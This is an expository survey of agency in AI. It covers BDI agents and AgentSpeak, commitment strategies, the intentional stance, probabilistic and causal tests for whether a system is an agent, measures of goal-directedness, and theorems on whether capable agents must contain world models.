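The last step makes the agent roughly single-minded. Nothing in the cycle requires the agent to compare all its options again after each action.

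Rao (1996) observed that working systems tended to treat beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures, not as operators in a logic, because proving theorems in the logics was too complex. Rao tried to close this gap between the logics and working systems with AgentSpeak(L), a language now usually called AgentSpeak, by giving an exact account of how such programs run. In the lecture slides *BDI Agents and AgentSpeak(L)*, each plan has a triggering event, a context that must follow from the agent's current beliefs, and a sequence of steps. An event is the addition (+) or deletion (−) of a belief or a goal, and it comes either from perception (external) or from a plan that needs a subgoal achieved (internal).

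### A parcel that moves

Suppose that, unlike in the original example, someone can move the parcel while the robot is on its way. The robot's beliefs are now all-or-nothing, as they are in the BDI logics, so a reading that names room A simply adds the belief that the parcel is there. In a simplified AgentSpeak notation, where an exclamation mark denotes a goal, its library might contain three plans:

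- `+!fetch : room_unknown <- take_reading; !fetch`
- `+!fetch : parcel_in(R) <- !go_to(R); enter(R)`
- `-parcel_in(R) : fetching <- abandon_plan(fetch); !fetch`

When the robot receives the goal `!fetch`, it doesn't know which room the parcel is in, so only the top plan applies. It takes a reading, which indicates room A, and adds the belief `parcel_in(a)`. The plan then posts `!fetch` again as an internal event. Now the middle plan applies, with A as the room. The robot adopts this plan as its intention and sets off down the corridor.

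When the robot is halfway to room A, a porter sends it a message that the parcel is now in room B. The robot deletes `parcel_in(a)` and adds `parcel_in(b)`. The deletion triggers the bottom plan, which abandons the trip to A and posts `!fetch` again. The middle plan applies again, now with B as the room, and the robot turns round. It keeps the goal of fetching the parcel even though it has given up its first way of achieving it.

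If the programmer had left out the bottom plan, the robot might have carried on to room A and lost 20 points, even though it believed that the parcel was in B. Basic AgentSpeak checks a plan's context only when it selects the plan, so the robot would have stopped only if the interpreter's clean-up step detected that the trip had become pointless. Rao and Georgeff's logic rules out an agent that keeps an intention it believes is hopeless, but a program whose data structures are called "beliefs" and "intentions" can still do this.

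The three kinds of commitment also lead to different behaviour here. A blindly committed robot would disregard the porter's message. A single-minded robot would turn round, but if the customer cancelled the order, it would keep trying to fetch the parcel as long as it believed this was possible. An open-minded robot would stop after the cancellation because it would no longer have the goal.

### Ideal reasoners and ready-made plans

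Bratman's theory is about agents with limited time to think, but the logics describe agents with unlimited powers of deduction. In Rao and Georgeff's system, an agent believes every logical truth and has each one as a goal and an intention. So the patient at the dentist intends that one plus one be two. Rao and Georgeff concede the problem and mention a weaker kind of logic that would partly solve it, but they don't adopt it. Creel and colleagues' repaired version of Cohen and Levesque's theory has the same problem.

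Many people who built agents had the more practical complaint that computers couldn't reason efficiently in these logics. Rao and Georgeff answered in 1995 that one can build a practical system by making simplifying assumptions and giving up some of the logic's expressive power. This is a fair defence of BDI as a way of designing software, but it leaves open how far the theorems apply to that software, as the robot that walks on to room A illustrates.

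Another objection is that a standard BDI agent chooses plans from a library that a programmer wrote, rather than making its own, and usually starts on a plan without first working out where it will lead. Starting early can be an advantage, because the agent can fill in the details of a partial plan as it learns more, but it is riskier when actions are irreversible or use up scarce resources. One reply is to add a planner, a program that constructs new sequences of actions. *Planning in BDI Agents* surveys ways of doing this and describes a basic interpreter into which the different kinds of planner can fit.

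A language model could also supply what the programmer left out. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) suggest starting with a traditional agent and letting a language model handle the practical details of complex actions, while the agent checks that the result is the expected one. In their example, a system has to make an appointment with a particular person. When that person is unavailable, it books someone else instead of trying another day. An agent with an explicit goal could detect that this doesn't achieve the goal. An explicit goal also helps an agent decide when to give up, for example when it has checked every reasonable flight from Amsterdam to Paris and the only one left goes via Rome. Dignum and Dignum don't test this combination, so it is unclear how much the explicit goals would improve on a language model with good instructions.

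### Does an agent need intentions at all?

Some sociologists and researchers on groups of agents doubted that the three attitudes in Rao and Georgeff's theory (beliefs, desires and intentions) were enough, but Rao and Georgeff didn't claim that they were. Wooldridge and Jennings also treated the right combination of attitudes as a matter of debate. Decision theorists doubted that agents needed all three. In their view, an agent with probabilities and payoffs can calculate the best action, and calling that action an intention adds nothing.

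One of Rao and Georgeff's own constructions seems to support the decision theorists. It starts with a decision tree that has choice nodes for the agent's decisions and chance nodes for events the agent doesn't control. It removes the chance nodes by making a separate tree for each way those events could turn out. The probabilities of these trees become the agent's beliefs, and the payoffs on their branches become its desires. A rule such as maximising expected utility then selects the best branches, which become its intentions. So at any moment, the beliefs, desires and rule determine the intentions.

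Rao and Georgeff argue that a system needs intentions because thinking takes time. Their example is OASIS, an air-traffic management system that was then on trial at Sydney airport. Such a system has to put arriving aircraft in order, but the wind can change while it is calculating or while the aircraft are flying to meet their assigned landing times. Under decision theory, the system would recalculate after every change, but something else might change before it finished. An ordinary program, such as one for payroll, would run to the end without checking whether its results were still useful. To avoid both problems, the system has to store its latest choice and keep to it until something important happens. They call this stored choice the system's intention.

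Suppose the corridor takes the parcel robot ten steps, and thinking through all its options takes as long as one step. If it reconsiders before every step, the trip takes as long as 20 steps. If it reconsiders only once, halfway along, the trip takes as long as 11 steps, but the robot may walk up to five steps in the wrong direction before it notices that the parcel has moved.

David Kinny and Georgeff studied this trade-off experimentally in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used a version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and an agent scores points by reaching them before they disappear. They varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before replanning. A *bold* agent finished its whole plan before replanning, while a *cautious* one replanned after every step. They measured each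 agent's score as a fraction of the points available.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared, so they did better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time. Kinny and Georgeff also tested bold agents that planned again as soon as their target hole disappeared, and these did better than bold agents that didn't react. This strategy resembles single-minded commitment, since the agent keeps to its plan until it learns that the plan can't succeed.

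The experiment supports storing a plan and limiting how often the agent reconsiders it, but no single degree of commitment was best in every setting. The benefit also depends on Rao and Georgeff's stated assumption that the agent can detect important changes instantly. It is easy to notice that a hole has vanished on a small grid, but it may be much harder to tell whether a change in the wind matters to a whole sequence of aircraft. If finding out takes as long as planning again, commitment saves no time.

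A decision theorist can accept all this and treat reconsidering as one more action, with its own advantages and disadvantages. Rao and Georgeff themselves mention this approach. Decision theory would then cover when to reconsider, but the agent would still have to remember what it had decided.

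## Is agency a fact about a system or a way of describing it?

The programmer of a belief-desire-intention system decides which of its data structures to call beliefs and which to call intentions. Nobody assigns these labels in a bacterium, a firm or a trained neural network, yet people still explain the behaviour of these things by attributing wants to them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that such explanations are often justified because they succeed in predicting behaviour.

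### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer uses the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that the system will work as designed. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer usually does best with the intentional stance. They can expect it to take an undefended queen without knowing anything about its code. In Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour, and there is no further question about whether it *really* has them.

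John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, approached the question as an engineer and came to a similar view. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) distinguishes whether ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* from whether it is *useful*. It is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. McCarthy is willing to ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat, which might have just three: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right.

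The hardest case for this view is a program whose complete listing we have, since we could in principle find out what it will do without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy gives several reasons to mention them anyway. We often can't observe the program's current state, and simulating the program and its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. A claim about its beliefs may also cover more cases than any finite number of simulations. Finally, describing a program's beliefs can help us repair it. Someone who sees the parcel robot repeatedly enter the wrong room might guess that it trusts its scanner too much, and then look for the line of code that contains 0.8.

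As McCarthy says, all these reasons come from limits on what people can find out and calculate. They are reasons to talk about a machine's beliefs, but they don't obviously show that the machine has any.

The same doubt applies to recent AI agents. Levine accepts that calculators and compilers can't have goals because the goals belong to their human operators, but doesn't accept this argument for AI agents. Levine points out that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. This is good evidence that people find the intentional stance helpful, but weaker evidence that the agent was trying to do anything.

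### The light switch

Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, describes a light switch as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will and does so exactly when it believes we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking it. This description is coherent and fits everything the switch does, but Shoham says it "does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler mechanical explanation.

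One can ascribe beliefs and desires to simple systems other than light switches. Wooldridge and Jennings cite a doctoral thesis by Seel, which showed that one can do so consistently for very simple automata. If fitting such a description were enough to make something an agent, almost everything would be one.

Shoham accepts that anything can count as an agent if someone chooses to analyse and control it in mental terms, and concludes that "agenthood is in the mind of the programmer". To stop programmers from labelling parts of a machine arbitrarily, Shoham sets three conditions for using a word such as "belief": there must be a precise theory of the word's meaning that roughly matches its ordinary meaning, the part of the machine it describes must obey that theory, and the theory must be of real use in analysing or designing the machine.

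Computer network researchers met these conditions for the word "know". In their theory, a processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every state of the whole network compatible with the processor's own state. They could then prove results about networks using arguments such as "processor B won't send its next message because it knows that processor A doesn't yet know the network is working again". They could have replaced each mention of knowledge with a statement about the processors' states, but the proofs would have been much harder to follow. The light switch might meet Shoham's other conditions, but it fails the requirement that the theory be useful.

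Usefulness is an awkward test of agency because it depends on who is describing the system. Wooldridge and Jennings observe that the more we know about a system, the less we need intentional explanations of it. An engineer who understands a thermostat may have no use for its "beliefs", while a guest in the house may find them useful. If agency were just usefulness to an observer, the thermostat would be an agent for the guest but not for the engineer. This reasoning is even less plausible when applied to people, since a neuroscientist who learned to predict someone's every movement from physics wouldn't have shown that the person had no beliefs.

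### Same behaviour, different insides

Realists about the mind hold that whether a system has beliefs depends on what goes on inside it. The philosopher Ned Block gave a well-known argument for this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines a machine that can hold an hour of typed conversation as well as a person can. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. After each message from the other party, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints its next line.

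We can predict this machine's behavior with the intentional stance as well as we can predict a person's. But Block thinks it is no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. The parcel robot that looks up its actions in a table is a small version of the same machine. If Block is right, no amount of successful prediction can establish that a system thinks.

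Block's point was that a system's behaviour and what is inside it are different things. One can object that his machine could never exist. If the person had just ten sensible things to type at each of a hundred turns, the list would need at least 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But this shows only that behaviour is good evidence of what is inside real systems.

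*Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett's fullest defence of the intentional stance, argues that beliefs are patterns in behaviour, and that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could arrange the cells to form a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict the grid by applying the rule to every cell, or by asking what a good chess move would be, which takes far less work but carries a small risk of error. An observer who never noticed the chess would miss something real, even though chess is not part of the rule for the cells.

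This is a good answer to the problem of the engineer and the guest, because a pattern exists whether or not a particular observer needs it. It also explains the light switch, whose mechanical description is already so short that adding beliefs and desires can't make it shorter.

Dennett's idea of a real pattern doesn't really answer Block. The machine with the list and a person who says the same things produce the same pattern for an hour, so someone who identifies beliefs with patterns in behaviour has to treat them alike for that hour. Dennett also accepts that two observers may see different patterns in the same behaviour, each making different mistakes, and that there may be no further fact about which of them is right. Realists find this hard to accept. But the idea does suggest something researchers can calculate, namely how well each kind of description predicts what a system does.

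### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a problem in probability. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two families of hypotheses. A *device* hypothesis is a rule that gives outputs directly from inputs. An *agent* hypothesis is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. If the observer initially gives the two families equal probability, then by Bayes's rule

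P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_agent / ( *M*_agent + *M*_device ),

where *M*_agent is the probability that the agent hypotheses, averaged by their prior weights, gave to the actions that the system took, and *M*_device is the same for the device hypotheses.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move depended only on the triangle's last move and on what was directly in front of it. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle's goal was to reach one of the balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, *M*_agent was e^−11.31 and *M*_device was e^−18.16, so the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. The triangle could be inefficient and still count as an agent. It once took 66 steps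 to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the agent hypotheses still predicted its path better than the device hypotheses did.

A system can count as an agent on this account even if it only reacts to its latest input. For example, the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "if the room is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the goal-based one, "keep the room near the set temperature".

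Connecting the thermostat to an air conditioner seems to settle the matter. Suppose the device and agent hypotheses both allow a 5% chance of error at each step, and the agent hypothesis assumes the thermostat knows what its output does. In a cold room, an agent that wanted warmth would leave the air conditioner off, but the thermostat turns it on. Each step therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the device hypothesis by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If the odds start even, they reach nearly 7,000 to one after three steps.

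But the agent hypothesis still predicts the thermostat's behaviour perfectly if we suppose that it wants warmth and *believes* it is still connected to a heater. The general version of Orseau and colleagues' method allows for agents that start with a wrong model of their environment and learn from experience. A learner would eventually notice that the room gets colder whenever it signals for heat, so a long enough run would count against this kind of agent too. It would not count against an agent that never revises its false belief, because such an agent does exactly what the device does.

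The results also depend on which hypotheses the observer includes. In one run, the triangle headed towards one balloon and then switched to another. The observer clearly classified it as an agent if the hypotheses allowed agents to change their goals, and as a device if they didn't. In another run, the triangle followed the walls and the observer strongly favoured the device hypotheses, but wall-following wasn't one of the four goals it considered. Maes would probably have described wall-following as pursuing a goal.

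The problem remains even if the device family contains every computer program, with shorter programs weighted more heavily, because some of those programs work out the best action for a goal. Describing an agent as a device then takes a description only a fixed amount longer. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising programs for their running time, but if the penalty doesn't count the time agents spend planning, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest giving the agents' goals a lower prior weight to correct for this, which amounts to choosing where to put the boundary between agents and devices.

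*Discovering Agents* also objects that the method considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to reducing the flow of water, but it isn't trying to reduce it.

### Changing what the actions do

The rock isn't an agent by the definition in *Discovering Agents*, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. To apply the definition, an experimenter has to change how the world works and see whether the system's policy changes too.

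The procedure uses two kinds of variable. *Object-level* variables are things like where a mouse goes and whether it gets cheese. *Mechanism* variables are the rules behind them, such as how slippery the floor is, where the cheese is likely to be, and how the mouse decides. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the system learn about the change, and records which other mechanisms respond.

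In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Now suppose the experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. The two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side. Its decision rule therefore responds to both mechanisms.

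A further step identifies what the mouse wants. If the experimenter ensures that the mouse's position doesn't affect whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The mouse does respond to changes in how it gets the cheese, even though nothing further depends on the cheese, so the procedure labels the cheese as the mouse's utility. It labels the mouse's choice as a decision because the mouse stops adapting altogether if its choice has no effects. The paper proves that the procedure labels everything correctly under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

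The rewired thermostat fails this test because its rule stays the same. But designers who had known about the air conditioner would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat *together with its design process* is an agent. The paper treats most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. A policy frozen after training usually won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the training process would have produced a different policy had the change been present during training. The paper concludes that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

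This test separates the two parcel robots that follow the same policy. Suppose someone rewires the motors so that the command to enter room A takes the robot into room B. If someone tells the robots about this, the one that plans can work out a new policy, but the one with the table will carry on as before. This goes some way towards satisfying the realist. It doesn't go all the way, because a larger table could include separate rows for each way of wiring the motors, and a robot with that table would pass. The test covers more behaviour than Orseau and colleagues' method does, but it still covers only behaviour. (For systems that adapt well enough to a wide range of changes, Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, show how to recover a causal model of the environment from the policy.)

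The procedure is known to count a person and a robot assistant as a single agent if they share the same utility. It can also miss an agent that influences its own reward only through how another agent responds to its policy. To use the procedure, the experimenter must be able to change mechanisms one at a time and make sure the system can find out about each change, which is feasible in a software simulation but much harder in an office or an economy.

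### Measuring goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is an agent, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how goal-directed a system is. Its measure is how much better one can predict the system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

The difficulty is that a utility function alone doesn't predict how well a system will do, since a clumsy mouse may want cheese as much as a skilful one. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the system could have. For each level, they find the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving it, so that they assume nothing else about the system. When there is a single decision *d* in a situation *s*, these policies have the form

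π_β(*d* | *s*) ∝ exp( β × E[*U* | *d*, *s*] ).

The number β represents how rational the system is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best action. If there are *n* possible actions, the goal-directedness of a policy π towards *U* is

max_β E_π[ log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ].

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Setting β = log 2 gives the best predictions, because it matches the mouse's 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The average log-probability of these predictions is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50, compared with log 0.5, or −0.69, for random guesses. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between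 two actions.

The score is best understood as the strength of the evidence that a system is pursuing a goal. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal next to a cliff while wind sometimes blew it off course. When MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by enlarging the goal area, the score for the best policy went down. Reaching a larger area is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it, because more policies would end up there.

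The rewired thermostat shows that the measure, oddly, scores a system that reliably makes things worse as highly as one that reliably makes them better. Suppose the utility function rewards temperatures near the set point. With a heater attached, the thermostat always chooses the better of its two outputs, so it scores 0.69. With an air conditioner attached, it always chooses the worse one, since it cools a cold room and leaves a hot room hot. It still scores 0.69, because β can be negative and its choices are just as predictable.

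MacDermott and colleagues point out this property and suggest a remedy: giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance, so that the rewired thermostat would score −0.69. They keep the unsigned version for simplicity, and note that it fits the idea of measuring how unlikely a result is to be an accident. But the thermostat was never directed at making the room cold, and that result is an accident of the wiring. The measure can't detect this because it doesn't compare the thermostat's behaviour under the two wirings. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a utility function may predict behaviour well in one set of conditions and badly in another, and suggest using interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* to find the goals that persist.

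The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher measures. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, because one can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think there would be little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. A system may also get a low score because the researcher didn't measure the outcomes it was pursuing, so a low score is only weak evidence that a system has no goals. The calculations may also be impractical for large systems, and they require running different policies in the system's environment, so records of past behaviour aren't enough.

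### Choosing a frame

All three methods require someone to choose the hypotheses or variables first. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that this is unavoidable. They start from a definition in the philosophy of biology, under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a *reference frame*, a set of prior commitments about what counts as meeting them.

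- *Boundary.* If a person feels their way with a stick, one can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the environment. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers, and this can change which policy is best for it.
- *Source of action.* A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't seem to be the source of its movement, while a bird flapping its wings does. But Abel and colleagues point out that formal tests for this, including the one in *Discovering Agents*, give different answers for different choices of causal variables.
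- *Goal.* One can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that gives every outcome zero is consistent with any behaviour at all, so recovering a system's preferences from its behaviour always takes some further assumption. Someone has to decide which goals are meaningful.
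- *Adaptation.* A fixed policy responds differently to different observations, which looks like adaptation. But it always responds to the same observation in the same way, so one can also say that it never adapts.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. They describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, but suggest that predictive power might be a good basis for choosing one. They give a philosophical argument, not a proof, and don't formally define "frame".

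The best reply is that agency does depend on a frame, but this doesn't make it arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet a train still has a correct speed relative to the track. Most of the apparent disagreement about the thermostat disappears in the same way. The thermostat adapts to the air conditioner only if we count its designers as part of the system. Including or excluding them gives answers about two different systems, and someone who accepts both answers can predict what will happen in each case. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply for boundaries, but say their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

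McCarthy's skiing example helps with the other conditions. One ski instructor says that a student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, and another says that the problem was where he put his weight. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first instructor was right. They share a theory of skiing in which the bend of the knees can change while everything else stays the same. Within that theory the question has a definite answer, and they can reach it without imagining a whole alternative world. McCarthy suggests treating *deliberate action* in the same way. An action is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different, and this may make sense only within an approximate theory of the machine. The choice of theory isn't arbitrary, because some theories of skiing would be useless for teaching anyone to ski.

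The comparison with speed is limited because nobody has a rule for translating between descriptions of agency. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed in one frame into the speed in another, so people who use different frames can check that they agree. Two researchers who reach different verdicts on whether an AI system is an agent may be unable to tell whether they disagree about what it will do or have only described it differently. They can settle some cases by asking each other for a prediction, such as what the system will do when its actions stop having their usual effects.

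## Must a capable agent contain a model of its environment?

An agent that keeps succeeding when its goals or circumstances change seems to need some knowledge of what its actions do. Several theorems make this precise by showing what someone could learn about an environment from the choices of an agent that performs well in it. Whether the agent therefore *contains* a model depends partly on the definition of a world model.

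### Predictors, simulators and maps

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. AI researchers now use "world model" for several different things. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company that builds such models, classifies them by their output. A *renderer* outputs images, such as a video of a drone's flight over a city. The buildings may look flawless from above but lack the consistent geometry needed for someone to drive between them. A *simulator* outputs the state of the world, with geometry and physics accurate enough for an architect or a robot to rely on. A *planner* outputs actions.

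Other researchers use the term for a representation of the environment's current state, such as the positions of game pieces that they find encoded inside a network trained on lists of moves. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the term broadly enough to cover most of these uses, as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

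Definitions this broad can make the question too easy. If a planner is a world model, every agent that has learned to choose actions contains one. The theorems use the narrower meaning that is standard in reinforcement learning, in which a world model takes the present state and an action and predicts what happens next. If the agent can see the state, its world model is just the transition rule *T*. Predicting one step is enough, because one can feed each prediction back in to simulate any sequence of actions. A map of the present state is not enough. It might show that the parcel is in room A without implying anything about what happens when the robot pushes the door. (Whether such a map amounts to a belief is a separate question.)

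### Regulators and robots

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Conant and Ashby measure a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the outcomes are predictable. A room that always ends up at 45°C therefore counts as perfectly regulated, even if that is too hot for the people in it.

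Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than the title of their paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, suggests. *Robust agents learn causal world models* explains that the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. Conant and Ashby called this a model because it maps each state of the system to a response. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the response could be the same for every state. For example, if a heater is so weak that the best policy is to leave it on all day, a switch fixed in the "on" position is a good regulator, and by this definition it is a "model" of the room.

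John Wentworth's essay *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) gets closer to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title by changing the problem. Conant and Ashby's regulator sees the whole state of the system when it acts, so it has nothing to infer or remember. Wentworth's regulator receives its information first, can keep only a summary, and later finds out which of many games it has to play. If the games are varied enough, the summary has to include the regulator's belief state, though this is not a model of what actions lead to. The later theorems also require success at many tasks instead of one.

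Rodney Brooks, whose robots did not use symbolic reasoning, argued the opposite in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He wrote that explicit models get in the way, and that it is better for a robot to use the world as its own model by sensing it again whenever it needs information. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected empty drinks cans from offices. Its fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them, so no part of the robot had to record that a can was there.

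Richens and colleagues acknowledge that later work has largely supported Brooks, since many agents now handle a wide range of tasks without being given an explicit model. But Brooks objected to representations that engineers build in. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) note in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that this leaves open whether successful systems rely on *implicit* models, which nobody built in.

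### Adapting to changed conditions

*Robust agents learn causal world models* concerns agents that keep making good decisions after someone intervenes in their environment. An intervention changes the value of some variable, or hides one of the agent's observations. The agent is told what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. Its *regret* is the difference between its expected utility and that of the best policy for those conditions.

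The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment, which cured some of their diseases and caused side effects. The doctor can't try out random decisions, so to do well the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

The proof recovers this kind of knowledge by finding the points at which an agent switches from one choice to another. Levine illustrates the method with a choice between two treatments, to which numbers are added here. Suppose drug X cures only bacterial infections, with probability *p*, and drug Y cures only viral ones, with probability *q*. An experimenter arranges for a fraction α of the patients to have bacterial infections and the rest to have viral ones. The doctor knows α but not which patients have which infection. X is the better choice if α*p* is greater than (1 − α)*q*,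 and Y is better if it is smaller. If the doctor switches from Y to X at α = 0.4, then 0.4*p* = 0.6*q*, so anyone who knows that the doctor chooses well can infer that X is one and a half times as effective as Y.

Other interventions give other equations. The paper proves that, for almost all decision problems of this type, the switching points together determine a complete causal model of everything that influences the agent's utility, including which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. The model is exact if the agent has no regret. If the regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. The exceptions are coincidences, such as a variable that changes how widely the utility varies but never its average, and so affects no decision.

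This is more than an agent could get from correlations. If two variables tend to rise and fall together, either might be causing the other, and you usually can't tell which from records of their values. An agent that responds well to interventions on both has to act as though it knows which one causes the other.

The theorem has two demanding conditions. First, the agent must do well under interventions on every relevant variable, though the paper suggests that an agent that does well under interventions on fewer variables would still reveal part of the causal model. Second, the agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. A doctor's diagnosis meets this condition because it doesn't change which disease the patient has. A robot moving around a building violates it because where the robot goes now affects what it can do next.

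### Either-or questions

Richens and colleagues drop the second condition and consider an agent that can pursue many goals in a single environment. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see, and at least two actions. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities must stay fixed.

The original parcel task doesn't qualify, because the parcel is hidden and the task ends when the robot enters a room. Suppose instead that the robot makes endless rounds of the building and can see everything that matters. The door to room A sticks, and opens with probability *P* each time the robot pushes it. We want to find *P* from the robot's choices, without watching the door.

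The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of *n* such sub-goals has *depth* *n*. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer.

The agent is a policy that gives an action for each history and goal, without randomness. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − *d*) times the highest chance any policy could achieve, where *d* is the agent's *failure rate*. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and *d* is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The agent can be built or trained in any way, and it need not have consistent preferences.

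To find *P*, we give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- beep, then push the door ten times and have it open *at most* *k* times;
- flash a light, then push the door ten times and have it open *more than* *k* times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only choose the more likely alternative. Its first action, a beep or a flash, reveals its choice. If *P* is 0.7, the door opens at most six times with probability 0.35 and at most seven times with probability 0.62. A perfect robot will therefore flash when *k* is 6 and beep when *k* is 7. If we try every *k* from 0 to 10, we see it switch at 7 and estimate *P* as 7/10.

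A less reliable robot gives us a less precise estimate. If *d* is 0.5, it may choose the worse alternative whenever that alternative is at least half as likely as the better one. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, so our estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. More pushes would help, because the fraction of pushes that open the door tends to get closer to *P*. Each push adds two sub-goals (going to the door and pushing it, then getting the required result), and the initial signal adds one, so a goal with *N* pushes has a depth of 2*N* + 1.

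Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate *P̂* obtained in this way satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) ).

If *P* is 0.5, a perfect agent tested at depth 51 (25 pushes) gives an error bound of 0.10. An agent with *d* = 0.75, which may succeed only a quarter as often as the best policy, gives the same bound at depth 201 (100 pushes). Both bounds are loose, since calculating the exact binomial probabilities shows that the error can't exceed 0.02 for the first agent or 0.04 for the second.

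We can recover the whole transition rule by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state. So even if an agent usually fails, its policy must encode accurate transition probabilities, provided its success rate on long goals stays above some fixed fraction of the best possible rate.

The bound is less informative about rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability. The agent might therefore treat an event that happens once in a thousand attempts as impossible, which could matter a great deal if the event is an accident.

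### Agents that only want immediate results

The theorem requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is perfect at every goal it can achieve with its next action but may be useless at longer goals. They prove that knowing this agent's policy does not narrow the range of possible values for any individual transition probability.

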